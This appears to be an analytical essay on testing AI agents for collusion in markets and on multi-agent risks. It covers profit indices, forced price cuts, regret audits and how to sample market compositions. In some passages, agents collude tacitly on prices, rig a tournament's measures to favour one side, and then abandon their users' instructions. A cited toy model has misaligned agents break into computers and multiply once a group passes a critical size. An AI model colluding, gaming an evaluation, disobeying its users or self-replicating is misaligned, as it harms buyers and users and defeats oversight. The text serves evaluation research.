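An agent's effect on a market can depend on the other agents in it, so testers can't always measure agents separately and add up the results. In Werner's two-seller markets, replacing one person with a Q-learner raised the average price by 0.13, and replacing the second person raised it by another 1.36. In Lee's study, the results of markets that mixed different language models also differed from the average of the single-model markets, though less reliably.

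Groups can also do much worse than their members. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. Facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that together pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85 percent of 400 discussions, and groups of the other models in only 17 to 36 percent. The agents settled too early on what everyone already knew. Tests of single agents alone would have rated all the models as almost perfect.

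Another problem is that copies of one model tend to do the same thing. When 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name. In a writing workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. Agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all chose the same strategy and stopped cooperating in the same round, which lowered everyone's reward.

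A test of one agent can measure how often it makes a mistake, but not whether other agents make it at the same time. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 5 percent chance of making a certain bad decision. On average 1.5 of them will make it, whether or not they decide independently. But the chance that all 30 make it is practically zero if they decide independently, and 5 percent if they always decide alike. A test of one agent gives the same result in both cases. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models.

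Anthropic concludes from such findings that coordination does not naturally emerge from greater intelligence or from alignment at the individual level. Hammond and colleagues had made a similar argument in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They sort the failures of groups into conflict, collusion, and miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in each other's way, and they argue that making each agent safe does not prevent any of these. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote in 2025 that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe collection of agents. It was writing about agents that a single organisation controls, so the problem can arise without competing firms.

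One example is enough to prove that safe agents can make an unsafe group, but it doesn't show how often they do. Anthropic's results suggest that better models help, since Mythos 5 did best in both the group decisions and the conflicts. None of the experiments compared models' scores on the behavioral audit with their behavior in groups, which would directly measure how well the individual tests predict group behavior.

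### How far the argument reaches beyond pricing

Some models keep prices high so consistently that a developer could discover this without using anyone else's model. In Lee's experiment, four Claude sellers ended close to monopoly profit, and forecasts from markets where all sellers used the same model ranked the mixed markets fairly well. This is good evidence that a full simulation of the market is not always necessary. Letting a model compete with copies of itself takes few resources and would have exposed the most obvious cases. However, this is already a population-level evaluation, so it supports the case for testing groups. It also cannot show how the model will behave with other companies' models. In Lee's markets, the same Claude sellers earned far less alongside DeepSeek.

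A harder objection is that the model is perfectly aligned with its user, and that the instruction or the market is to blame for the harm to buyers. The sellers in these experiments were told to maximise profit, and they did. A human manager who left the price alone after noticing that undercutting leads to price wars would be praised by the owner and would break no American law. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* draws this kind of lesson from the Arena, warning companies against giving agents a narrow target and too much freedom, and recommending that a person review price changes and supplier negotiations above a set level of risk or value.

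The objection is largely right about tacit collusion, and it gives a reason not to call every high price an alignment failure. It is less convincing for the cartels in the Arena, because a human manager with the same target would still have to obey the law. It also doesn't make isolated tests better at predicting prices, and a regulator or marketplace operator still needs to know what price a group of obedient sellers will reach, whoever is to blame. Better instructions don't easily solve the problem either, because Keppo and colleagues' warning against collusion lowered GPT-5 mini's prices almost to cost.

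Pricing may also be unusual, because the same few sellers meet thousands of times, can see each other's prices, and gain from customers who have no say in the game. Few tasks given to AI agents have all of these features. In the apple-collecting game that Lanctot and colleagues studied, changing partners made almost no difference. Results from Q-learners therefore don't justify concluding that coding assistants will conspire against their users.

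Anthropic's experiments partly answer this objection. In them, groups of agents went wrong in shared software projects, job queues and discussions, none of which involve setting prices. But the failures were mostly clumsiness and conflict, which are almost the opposite of collusion, and the groups consisted largely of copies of one model, so the experiments add less variety in partners than in tasks. The pricing finding that an agent's behaviour depends on its partners carries over to other tasks, but a tester has to measure the size of that effect again for each kind of task. The tendency towards high prices may not carry over at all.

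The remedy also carries a risk, because an agent that never adjusts to others can neither collude nor cooperate. Anthropic had 45 agents search for security flaws in open-source software while sharing findings on a forum. They found 266, while agents working separately found 21. The group had an advantage, since it used about four times as much computation and could search more widely. Within the code that the separate agents had to search, the two methods used similar amounts of computation per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, though, so the group found many that the separate agents had missed. In another experiment, on a shared software project, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided the conflicts of earlier models mainly by hardly touching each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared its work and got most of it accepted.

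Developers who trained agents to ignore each other would lose both this and the truces. But cooperation between agents is not always good for their users. In several of the conflicts over the programming language, Mythos 5 agents settled on a winner by holding a tournament to see which version of the software performed best. The agent working in Rust considered which measures would look neutral and still favour Rust. After it won, the other two agents accepted the result and stopped following their own users' instructions.

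## How to measure collusion in a group of agents

A tester who puts several agents in one market still has to decide what to measure. The tester can't tell from high prices alone why they stay high, and looking only for threats would miss high prices that persist without them. Methods also differ in the access they require, from one seller's sales records to frozen copies of every agent in the market.

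### Profit, price and stability

The simplest instrument is a record of the outcome. It requires every seller's prices and sales, and enough knowledge of costs and demand to calculate the Nash and monopoly prices. Since a negative profit index can mean very high or very low prices, *Who Leads and Who Collects* also sorts each run into one of five outcomes, using its last 50 rounds. Two of its markets, with 20 runs each, came out as follows:

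| Outcome of a run | Four DeepSeek sellers | Two Gemini and two GPT sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Near monopoly: profit index of 0.6 or more | 5 | 6 |
| Partial collusion: profit index between 0.15 and 0.6 | 5 | 2 |
| Near Nash: profit index of 0.15 or less, at an ordinary price | 10 | 4 |
| Overpriced: average price more than 0.30 above the monopoly price | 0 | 8 |
| Below cost: average price under 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
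| Mean profit index | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Median profit index | 0.13 | 0.40 |

When runs fall into separate clusters, a tester has to count the runs in each cluster, because the mean and median can both be misleading. For the Gemini and GPT sellers, both fall in the range of partial collusion, but only two runs do. In eight runs, the sellers set the price so high that they drove away their own customers.

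Lee also calculates how much buyers gain from the market, on a scale where 1 is their gain at the Nash price and 0 is their gain at the monopoly price. If all four sellers charge 3.00, the profit index is −0.40 and the buyers' index is −0.52. If all four charge 0.90, which is below cost, the profit index is −0.89 and the buyers' index is 1.65. The profit index is negative in both cases, but the buyers' index distinguishes prices that are too high from prices that are too low.

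Stability matters because the average price in a drifting market depends on when the experimenter stops the run. Lee counts a run as settled if at most five of the last 50 rounds contain a price change of more than half a cent. Every run lasted 200 rounds because a pilot had shown that stopping runs once they looked settled would cut off late price changes, more so for some models than for others. Keppo and colleagues stopped runs early, so some of the prices they counted as settled might have changed again had the runs continued.

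Another reference point is the profit index that random pricing would produce, which is 0.38 in Arslan and colleagues' market. Den Boer and colleagues point out that the index also assumes sellers have equal demand.

The sellers' own descriptions are a poor substitute for these measures. Half of Lee's all-DeepSeek runs ended near the Nash price and the other half ended well above it. In both halves, the sellers wrote that they had reached tacit collusion.

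Testers can also overestimate how much data they have. Rounds in the same run resemble each other because prices stay the same once they settle. Lee compared 50-round segments and found intraclass correlations of 0.75 to 0.99, so at least three quarters of the variation in the profit index lay between runs. By the usual formula for clustered data, 20 runs of four segments each then carry as much information as 20 to 25 independent segments, not 80. Testers learn more by running more markets, since running each one for longer adds almost no information. A tester who treated the last 50 rounds of a run as 50 independent observations could report confidence intervals seven times too narrow.

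### A forced price cut and its correction

The forced deviation is the standard test for threats, but a rival may also lower its price after a forced cut without aiming to punish anyone. In the two-seller game, the best one-round reply to a price of 1.925 is 1.662, and the best reply to 1.662 is about 1.555. If one seller's price is cut from 1.925 to 1.662, a rival that always charges the best one-round reply would therefore lower its own price by about 11 cents, purely to earn more in the next round.

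Arslan and colleagues subtract this ordinary reaction. They let a frozen pair play 40 rounds to settle, and then continue the market twice from the same point, once with a forced cut and once without. The second branch is a control. If prices were moving in a cycle, the rival might have been about to lower its price anyway. The raw score adds up the gap between the rival's prices in the two branches over 25 rounds:

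$$E=\sum_{h=1}^{25}\left(r_h^{\text{control}}-r_h^{\text{cut}}\right)$$

They then calculate the same sum for an imaginary seller who charges the best one-round reply to whatever the deviating seller last charged. This seller never enters the market. Its score, $E_{\text{myopic}}$, is the part of the response that needs no threat to explain it, and the corrected score is

$$E_{\text{net}}=E-E_{\text{myopic}} .$$

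In an invented example, both sellers charge 1.78 and would keep doing so in the control branch. The experimenter forces seller 1 down to 1.60 for one round. The best reply to 1.78 is 1.605, so 1.605 is the baseline for measuring the imaginary seller's price cuts.

| Rounds after the cut | Seller 1's previous price | Rival's price | Rival's cut | Best one-round reply | Best responder's cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
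| 1 | 1.60 | 1.54 | 0.24 | 1.528 | 0.077 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.62 | 0.16 | 1.519 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.72 | 0.06 | 1.571 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0 | 1.605 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.46 | | 0.197 |

The corrected score is $0.46-0.197\approx 0.26$, so ordinary best responding explains 43 percent of what looked like punishment.

In the real experiment, it explained a third to a half of the raw score in three of the four conditions with visible prices, counting only the tests in which the rival could see the cut. In the fourth, correcting for it changed the score from 5.16 to −2.04. (Scores are in steps of the price grid, summed over rounds.) Published price wars after a forced cut therefore probably overstate how much the sellers punish each other, by an amount that will differ between markets.

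Arslan and colleagues prove that a rival who follows the best one-round reply slowly, late or smoothly scores about zero. More generally, if the rival moves $G$ times as far as the best responder in the long run, then $E_{\text{net}}=(G-1)E_{\text{myopic}}$. A positive score does not prove that the rival has a strategy of punishment, because an imitator can also produce one. In the invented example, a rival who copied seller 1's last price would have cut by 0.18, 0.20 and 0.08, which also adds up to 0.46. The score still correctly reflects the effect on the other seller, since copying makes undercutting less attractive.

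The correction can also subtract too much. A rival that punishes keeps the other seller's price low for longer, which gives the imaginary best responder more to react to and increases the amount subtracted. The sellers in this experiment also sorted prices into only four bands. In 43 percent of the tests, the forced cut stayed within a band, so the rival could not detect it and the corrected score was negative. With these problems and only five blocks of runs, Arslan and colleagues could not establish whether a stable partner increases punishment. They had expected only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect they cared about.

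When sellers could not see each other's prices, a test for punishment could not find any. Checking whether the forced price cut was profitable worked better. For pairs with a stable partner, a cut of four grid steps raised profit at once and met no response in 80 percent of tests. A tester should therefore record whether the forced cut was profitable as well as how the rival reacted. The tester should also force a cut by each seller in turn, since den Boer and colleagues' counterexample shows that one seller may retaliate while the other does not.

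### The best reply to a frozen rival

A forced cut tests one way of cheating. Dynamic programming, a method for solving problems in which each choice affects later ones, tests all of them. It needs the rival's complete frozen policy, the profit function and a discount factor. Let $r(s)$ be the price the rival charges in state $s$. If the seller charges $p$, the next state is the pair $(p,r(s))$, so the most the seller can earn from $s$ onwards satisfies

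$$V(s)=\max_p\left[\pi(p,r(s))+\delta\,V(p,r(s))\right].$$

A computer starts with a guess for the value of each of the 225 states, applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing, and compares the result with what the seller earns by carrying on as before. Using this calculation, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found an average gain of 17.5 percent, with a median of 16.2 percent and a maximum of 93.7 percent.

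Freezing the rival can make a deviation look profitable when it isn't. For instance, the seller using the price lottery against a no-regret learner would seem to gain by undercutting, but a learner that was still adapting would soon lower its price too. Finding no gain also doesn't show how high prices are, because two sellers at the Nash price can't gain by deviating either.

The exact method also needs a small market. A language model given 100 rounds of prices from two sellers, each with 15 possible prices, could receive about $10^{235}$ different histories, not counting variation in its own notes.

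A tester can instead train a new agent to look for the gain. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) restarted one Q-learner's training while keeping its rival frozen. The restarted seller learned to earn more than before if the two had been colluding, but not if the rival always charged the Nash price. This comparison is too easy, because no seller can exploit a rival that charges the Nash price in every state. A better comparison would use two sellers that had learned to price near the Nash level, because their responses in rarely visited states may be as exploitable as those of colluding sellers.

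Courthoud accepts that no authority could make firms retrain their software while every competitor keeps its pricing policy fixed. A more practical version of the test retrains a copy of one firm's software on that firm's own records, using the latest profit and next state observed for each price in each state. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, the retrained seller chose more competitive prices, but its profits did not rise significantly. Courthoud suspects that it overfitted to a few old observations. A policy change that does not raise profit is weak evidence that the old policy was collusive.

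### Random policies and hand-built punishers

Each of these results needs a baseline, such as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's sellers with random tables, which returned to their old prices 70 percent of the time. Another baseline is the tables that Calvano and colleagues' sellers begin with, which give 1.58 as the best price in every state. Two such sellers, frozen before any learning, would return to their old price within one round of every forced cut, so the trained sellers' 99 percent is unimpressive by comparison. A tester would benefit from running both baselines and measuring the size of the price war as well as the return.

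When a test finds no threat of punishment, the agent may have been unable to represent one. To check this, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishing policies by hand in the same 225-by-15 format that the Q-learners use. The first charged the Nash price whenever the rival's last price was too low. The second did the same but kept punishing after that, using its own previous price to track whether a punishment was under way. Against a scripted rival that undercut for five rounds, the first policy punished for exactly five rounds and the second punished permanently.

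The format can therefore represent a threat, so the absence of one tells us something about the learning. This doesn't show that Q-learning could ever have found these policies. A tester can also run the whole probe on hand-built punishers first, which the audit did not do, and distrust the probe if they score no higher than ordinary sellers. With a language model, the tester would instead instruct the model to retaliate against price cuts.

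### Policies as maps

Authorities will often lack the demand data needed to calculate the profit index and the exact best reply. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) presents a method that requires only the price each frozen seller would charge in every state. The method draws each state as a point with an arrow to the next state, and ignores the prices themselves.

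A game with three possible prices has nine states. If both sellers always charge the Nash price, all nine arrows lead to the same state. In a typical collusive equilibrium, seven states lead to the one where both charge the Nash price, which then leads back to the high price. The map of a collusive pair therefore has a bottleneck, and few arrows enter its resting point directly. Across 1,800 pairs of trained Q-learners in the 15-price market, three measures of the map's shape correlated with the profit index, with absolute values between 0.57 and 0.67.

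Correlations of that size account for a third to nearly half of the variation, which is enough to help decide which markets to investigate, but not enough to judge a single pair of sellers. The method also classes 28 equilibria in the three-price game as competitive, although 27 of them contain a high price protected by permanent punishment. It misses these high prices because its measures use only the largest connected part of the map. It also can't distinguish two sellers who always charge the monopoly price from two who always charge the Nash price, because the map doesn't include prices.

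### Harrington's laboratory test

In 2018 Harrington proposed banning pricing algorithms that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones, regardless of their effect in a particular case. Unlike a manager's strategy, a program can be inspected. An authority could read the code, or run the program on simulated market data and see how its prices respond. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* describes how testing on simulated data could work as a fixed rule. The regulator would publish a test procedure, sellers would upload their algorithms, and any that failed would be illegal.

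For example, a tester could show the program a history in which both sellers charged 1.925, and then the same history with the rival's last price changed to 1.66. The trigger seller would lower its price from 1.925 to 1.473. An ordinary best responder would lower its price too, so this test needs the same correction as the forced deviation.

Harrington suggested that in the simple market of Calvano and colleagues, the ban should cover any program that, in words Courthoud quotes, "conditioned price on a rival firm's past prices". He did not recommend this for real markets. Even in the simple market, the ban would miss sellers that keep prices high without seeing a rival's price. Courthoud trained Q-learners that saw only their own last price, in a market where customers hardly distinguished the products, and their profits ended closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level. When one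 seller was forced to cut its price, its rival carried on as before, while the seller that had made the cut lowered its own price further for a few rounds and lost money. Courthoud calls this self-punishment.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) raises a broader objection to laboratory tests. Pricing programs take in so much data that a tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the real market may supply quite different ones. A firm could also hide the collusive behaviour from the test, as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. This is a strong argument against treating a pass as proof that a program won't collude. A failure is still informative, because a program that visibly punishes price cuts in the laboratory is capable of doing so elsewhere.

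Such a test is also an isolated evaluation, so it would miss prices that depend on two programs learning together.

### The regret audit

Hartline and colleagues propose to audit what a seller did in the market instead. They define a seller as non-collusive if it comes close to the best reply to the conditions it faced, and measure the shortfall by calibrated regret, the stricter form of regret introduced earlier:

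$$R=\max_{\sigma}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_t(\sigma(p_t))-u_t(p_t)\right]$$

Here $u_t(p)$ is the profit the seller would have made in round $t$ at price $p$, with its rivals' prices held fixed, and $\sigma$ is a rule for replacing prices, such as "charge 1.662 wherever you charged 1.925". Regret is zero at the Nash price, but two sellers who both charge the monopoly price each have a regret of 0.074 a round. They fail the test even if a perfectly credible threat keeps the price up.

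The rule may replace each price differently. This matters in an example from Hartline and colleagues, in which one seller can recognise customers who won't pay much and charges them 0.30. It charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so it has no regret by the ordinary measure. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66, so it does have calibrated regret.

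For each round, the auditor needs the price, the quantity sold, and the probabilities with which the seller's program chose among its possible prices. The auditor uses the probabilities to estimate sales at prices the seller did not charge. If a program charges some price in only 5 percent of rounds, the auditor counts each sale at that price twenty times. The estimates are right on average but noisy. The original audit also works only if every price has some chance of being chosen. Hartline and colleagues show that a firm can meet this condition by adding a small amount of random pricing to any reasonably robust program. With 15 prices and a minimum chance of 1 percent each, however, the seller would set 15 percent of its prices at random.

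To pass, the estimated regret plus a safety margin must be no more than twice a target level. The margin grows when the data are thin, so it is up to the seller to supply enough evidence. The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable verdict is

$$T=2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\bar p}{\bar r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline\pi}+1\right)^2,$$

where $k$ is the number of possible prices, $\bar p$ the highest of them, $\bar r$ the target regret, $\underline\pi$ the smallest probability of any price, and $\alpha$ the accepted chance of error. With 15 prices up to 1, a target of 0.05, a smallest probability of 1 percent and a 5 percent chance of error, this comes to about 17 billion rounds, or 530 years at one round a second. Fewer may well be enough in practice, because the formula gives a safe number and not the smallest one. But the guarantee, as it stands, is out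 of reach for most shops.

The later paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drops the requirement that a seller sometimes charge every price. A shop that prefers 2.99 may never charge 3.00, for example. For each price the seller never charged, the refined audit assumes it would have sold as much as it did at the next lower price it charged. This is the least favourable assumption for the seller. A seller whose regret is still low can pass, which spares some competitive sellers a false alarm. A seller whose software is bad at finding profitable prices still fails. Hartline and his co-authors accept this because they consider good software easy to obtain.

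The most serious misses come from uncertainty about the seller's cost. The auditor knows only a range for that cost and uses whichever value in it makes the estimated regret smallest. In a simulation in the later paper, two Q-learners with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 usually ended at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller fails the audit if the auditor knows its cost but passes if the auditor considers 0.3 plausible.

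The same thing happens in the standard two-seller game. If both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.925, each would look perfectly competitive if its cost were about 1.53 instead of 1. An auditor therefore can't rule out competition without first ruling out a cost that high. Sellers can also pass the audit by ignoring information that would have led them to charge less. Hartline and colleagues fairly regard both as old problems of cartel enforcement, but a regulator would still have to investigate costs before relying on a pass.

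### How far the regret audit rescues tests of one agent

The regret audit examines one seller without needing access to anyone else's software, and a firm can comply whatever its rivals do. This seems to answer the complaint that single-agent tests miss collusion.

This audit is more useful to regulators than to developers. The seller's sales at each price depend on what its actual rivals charged, so the data already reflect the group's pricing. If a developer ran the same audit in a laboratory with scripted competitors, the result would describe only the seller's behaviour in that scripted market.

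A pass also covers only the period audited. If a seller's program tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one, and the competitive one runs, the seller passes. The audit is designed to allow this, because it tests the outcome and not the program. A model would need another audit as its memory grows or when it faces a new competitor.

A developer can obtain one kind of guarantee in isolation, because some learning algorithms provably achieve vanishing calibrated regret against any rivals. A language model prompted to set prices comes with no such proof. Even with a proof, the guarantee covers only the seller's own regret, not the market price, which can still end up near the monopoly level if a rival uses the price lottery. That rival would fail the audit. Sellers can be audited one at a time, but a conclusion about the market requires auditing all of them,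 because prices approach a correlated equilibrium only when every seller passes. In such an equilibrium, no seller could gain by replacing any of its prices, given what that price reveals about the others' prices.

### Which instrument detects which cause

The table gives the result to expect from each instrument when there is only one cause, assuming accurate cost figures and enough data. Real markets may combine several causes.

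| Cause of the high price | Profit and price | Corrected forced cut | Best reply to frozen rival | Regret audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of retaliation | Both high | Positive, if the rival can see the cut | No gain if the threat deters every plan | Both sellers fail |
| Coupled learning without memory | Both high | Zero or negative | Gain | Both sellers fail |
| Price cuts that nobody tries | Both high | Unpredictable, because the responses are barely trained | Gain | Sellers who would profit from a cut fail |
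| Price lottery against a no-regret seller | Both high | Zero or negative | Apparent gain for the lottery seller, which a live rival would remove | Lottery seller fails, the other can pass |
| Drift above the monopoly price | Price high, profit low | Positive if sellers copy each other | Gain | Sellers fail |

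## Choosing the population, the scale and the tester

The instruments described so far measure whichever market the tester sets up. The tester has to choose which agents meet and on what terms, and earlier experiments show that each choice can change the result.

### What the tester has to decide

The choice of models makes the largest known difference. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, four Claude sellers had a profit index of 0.79, while four GPT sellers with the same prompt and market had −0.15. Instructions matter too, as Fish and colleagues showed with two prompts, so a test with one prompt covers only one of the products that firms could build on a model.

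The number of sellers changes the result even when they all run the same model. In Keppo and colleagues' markets, the price index was 1.00 with three sellers and 0.26 with five. In Arslan and colleagues' experiment, keeping the same partner throughout raised the profit index by 0.27. In Bichler and colleagues' experiment, hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price index. Memory can matter as much as current information, as it did for Cahyono's agents with a history of collusion.

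A tester also has to decide whether the agents keep learning during the test. Rematched Q-learners stayed close to the competitive level when their learning was frozen, but those of Calvano and colleagues kept learning and regained most of their high profits.

The length of a run matters most in markets that are slow to settle. In the market with one seller from each of Lee's four models, the average profit index was 0.15 over the last 100 of the 200 rounds but 0.02 over the last 50, so it averaged about 0.28 between rounds 101 and 150. A tester who stopped at round 150 instead of round 200 would have reported mild collusion instead of none. In the all-Claude market, by contrast, the runs ranked almost the same in rounds 51 to 100 as at the end.

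Finally, some participants may be people. In Werner's two-seller markets, prices were much lower when a person replaced one of the two Q-learners. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, that firms build and test agents on the assumption that the customer is human, while more and more customers use agents of their own.

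Almost every pricing experiment represents customers by a formula, so it cannot show what shopping agents would do, though the formula gives some indication of their effect. Agents that compare every offer would make customers more sensitive to price differences, which corresponds to a lower $\mu$ in the pricing game. Halving $\mu$ to 0.125 lowers the two-seller Nash price from 1.47 to 1.25 but the monopoly price only from 1.93 to 1.86. The gap between the two prices widens from 0.46 to 0.61, so customers would benefit more from sellers competing instead of colluding.

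### The number of possible markets

Suppose a market has $n$ sellers and each runs one of $m$ models. If only the number of sellers running each model matters, the number of different compositions is

$$\binom{m+n-1}{n}.$$

Four sellers drawn from four models give 35 compositions. With ten models there are 715.

| Composition of the four sellers | From four models | From ten models |
|---|---|---|
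| All the same | 4 | 10 |
| Three of one model, one of another | 12 | 90 |
| Two of one model, two of another | 6 | 45 |
| Two of one model and two different others | 12 | 360 |
| All different | 1 | 210 |
| Total | 35 | 715 |

Lee ran 11 of the 35 markets, none of which had three sellers using one model and one using another. Markets with that split matter for a new release because they show what happens when one firm switches to a new tool and its competitors don't. They would also show whether a single GPT seller can unsettle prices in a market with three Gemini sellers. Two GPT sellers did so in a market with two Gemini sellers. The only market Lee ran with exactly one GPT seller included all four models, and prices settled there in 5 of 20 runs.

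Testing one composition with 20 runs of 200 rounds and four sellers takes 16,000 model calls. Lee made 176,000 calls in two sessions of just under three hours each. At that speed, testing all 35 compositions would take about 18 hours (560,000 calls), and testing all 715 would take about two weeks (about 11.4 million calls). Lee could not rule out that a provider had changed its model overnight between the two sessions, and such a change would be more likely during a two-week test.

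With cheap models, the calls would cost less than their number might suggest. Lee's models wrote about 90 tokens, or short pieces of text, per reply. If each prompt has about 1,000 tokens, a call costs 0.06 cents on average at list prices. All 35 compositions would then cost about $340, and all 715 about $7,000 if the other six models had similar prices. But if the models reasoned at length, using 5,000 tokens per call at an assumed $25 per million tokens, the 715 compositions would cost $1.4 million.

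These totals cover one prompt and one kind of market. Testing two prompts, two lengths of history, and both stable and changing partners would multiply them by eight, to about 92 million calls for ten models. Larger groups would require even more calls, because ten sellers drawn from ten models can form 92,378 compositions.

Some markets also need fewer than twenty runs, and others need far more. All-Claude runs differed little, so about 15 would be enough to bring the standard error of the average profit index (the typical size of its chance error) down to 0.05. A market of two Claude and two GPT sellers would need more than 200. A tester with a limited budget could run every chosen market a few times, then spend the rest on the markets whose results vary most.

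### Which compositions to test

Since nobody will run every composition of every group, the tester has to choose a sample. For four sellers and ten models, the main options compare as follows:

| Markets tested | Compositions | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies of each model | 10 | 160,000 |
| Every pair of models, with two sellers each | 45 | 720,000 |
| A new model with three copies of each of the other nine | 9 | 144,000 |
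| Every composition that includes the new model | 220 | 3,520,000 |
| Every composition | 715 | 11,440,000 |

A developer can most easily test copies of its own model together, because it needs nobody else's product. As the comparison of uniform and mixed markets showed, such tests give a rough ranking of mixed markets but can be far off for a particular market.

Testing every pair seems a natural improvement, since it lets each model meet every other. But Lee's pairs would hardly have helped to predict the market with all four models. The six two-model markets had an average profit index of 0.36, while the four-model market had 0.02. A common formula for mixtures instead starts from the average of the uniform markets and adds each pair's departure from its own forecast. Each pair is a smaller part of the four-model market, so its departure counts for a quarter:

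$$0.40+\tfrac14\,(0.16+0.25-0.19+0.06-0.36-0.15)\approx 0.34 .$$

Both forecasts are above the four-model market's 95 percent interval of −0.29 to 0.28. The forecasts also have errors, and this is a single case, but the result suggests that three or four different models can produce an outcome that no pair of them does.

A developer about to release a model mostly wants to know what the release will change. To find out, the tester can keep a reference population of models already in use, measure the outcomes in its markets, then replace one seller with the new model and measure again. The difference is the new model's effect. This takes few resources, and testers can compare successive models on the same scale. It works only as long as the reference population resembles the real one, and a developer who knows which models are in it could tune a new model to behave well with them.

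A safety tester may care more about the worst composition than the average one. An automated search could start with a few runs of many compositions, then do more runs of those with the worst results. The tester must first decide what "worst" means. By the profit index, the worst of Lee's markets was Gemini with Claude, at 0.92. Buyers in that market did about as badly as under a monopoly, with an index of buyers' gains of −0.01, but the all-Gemini market was worse on that index, at −0.19, because of the four runs that stayed far above the monopoly price.

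Searching for the worst composition also overstates how bad it is. If all 715 compositions had the same true profit index and each measured average had a standard error of 0.1, the highest average would be about 0.3 too high by luck. The tester should therefore run the worst composition again and report only the new results. Even then, the tester would know that a bad market is possible but not how common it is. To estimate what customers typically pay, a regulator would need a random sample of compositions, weighted by how often each occurs, which would require the kind of software census that Clark and Ershov proposed for petrol stations.

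### Melting Pot and tests with unfamiliar partners

Computer scientists were testing agents with unfamiliar partners well before language models set prices. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which extends work by Leibo and colleagues from 2021, provides a set of small video games in which several agents interact. The agents under test form the focal population and may train in the game beforehand. The tester then mixes them with a background population of agents they have never met, so the test measures how well they cope with unfamiliar partners in a familiar game.

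*Hypothetical Minds* (2024) later tested a language-model agent in four of the Melting Pot games, across 30 combinations of game and background bots. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) extended the question to situations where agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) tested a method for controlling many game characters in three of the Melting Pot games, with seven or eight agents at a time. It held back personalities for the test, whereas Melting Pot holds back partners.

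A pricing test could use Melting Pot's division into focal and background agents, but it would need a different score. Melting Pot rates the focal agents by how well they do. In a market, the agents that do best may be the ones that collude, and the customers who pay the higher prices are not players in the game. The tester would have to score the price or the customers' gains instead. A fixed background population would also miss part of what a new model can do, because the background agents don't adapt to it as live competitors would.

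### A theory of size

Most of the pricing experiments have two to four sellers, and some real groups of agents are thousands of times larger. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) argue from theory that a small group can be safe when a large group of the same agents is not. They model misaligned agents that break into computers and start more agents there. They call the model a toy theory, and nobody has observed the growth it describes.

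Let $N$ be the number of agents. In each interval of length $\tau$, a fraction $\mu$ of them shut down or lose their computers. (This $\mu$ has nothing to do with the one in the pricing game.) The agents make one joint attempt to break in, which succeeds with probability $p(N)$ and then adds $\kappa$ new agents for every existing one. The size of the group changes according to

$$\tau\,\frac{dN}{dt}=N\,\big[\kappa\,p(N)-\mu\big],$$

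so the group grows when $p(N)$ exceeds $\mu/\kappa$ and shrinks when it is lower. If the agents worked separately, their chance of success would not depend on $N$, and a group that shrank at one size would shrink at every size. But if they share what they discover, a larger group succeeds more often. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of failure falls with size according to

$$\frac{1-p(N)}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}=\left(\frac{N_{\text{ref}}}{N}\right)^{\beta},$$

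where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate at the tested size $N_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ measures how much the agents gain from working together. The group then starts to grow above

$$N_{\text{crit}}=N_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{1-\mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents that succeed 10 percent of the time, but the group needs a 20 percent success rate to grow. With $\beta=0.035$, the critical size is $16\times(0.9/0.8)^{28.6}\approx 463$. The laboratory would see the group shrink and might call the model safe, although 500 copies would multiply.

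The number 463 is only an illustration, because it is sensitive to $\beta$. Doubling $\beta$ lowers the critical size to 86, and halving it raises it to about 13,400. A laboratory would have to measure a very small effect of group size, since at $\beta=0.035$ doubling the group reduces its chance of failure by only 2.4 percent.

The threshold also depends on the assumption that a successful attempt adds agents in proportion to the size of the group. If a break-in always yielded the same number of computers, a large enough group would lose agents faster than it added them. Crawley and Tanaka accept that computers may become scarce and that defenders may detect large groups more easily, and they suggest letting $\kappa$ and $\mu$ vary with group size.

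Their practical advice is easier to defend than their numbers. They propose that laboratories increase the number of agents gradually, measure how the group's abilities change, and estimate the critical size again for every new generation of models. They point out that OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, while its published data on groups doing cybersecurity-related tasks cover at most 16 agents. In pricing, the danger does not simply grow with size, because more sellers usually mean lower prices. But Keppo and colleagues' price index rose from two sellers to three and then fell with four, so a tester cannot safely extrapolate from one size in pricing either.

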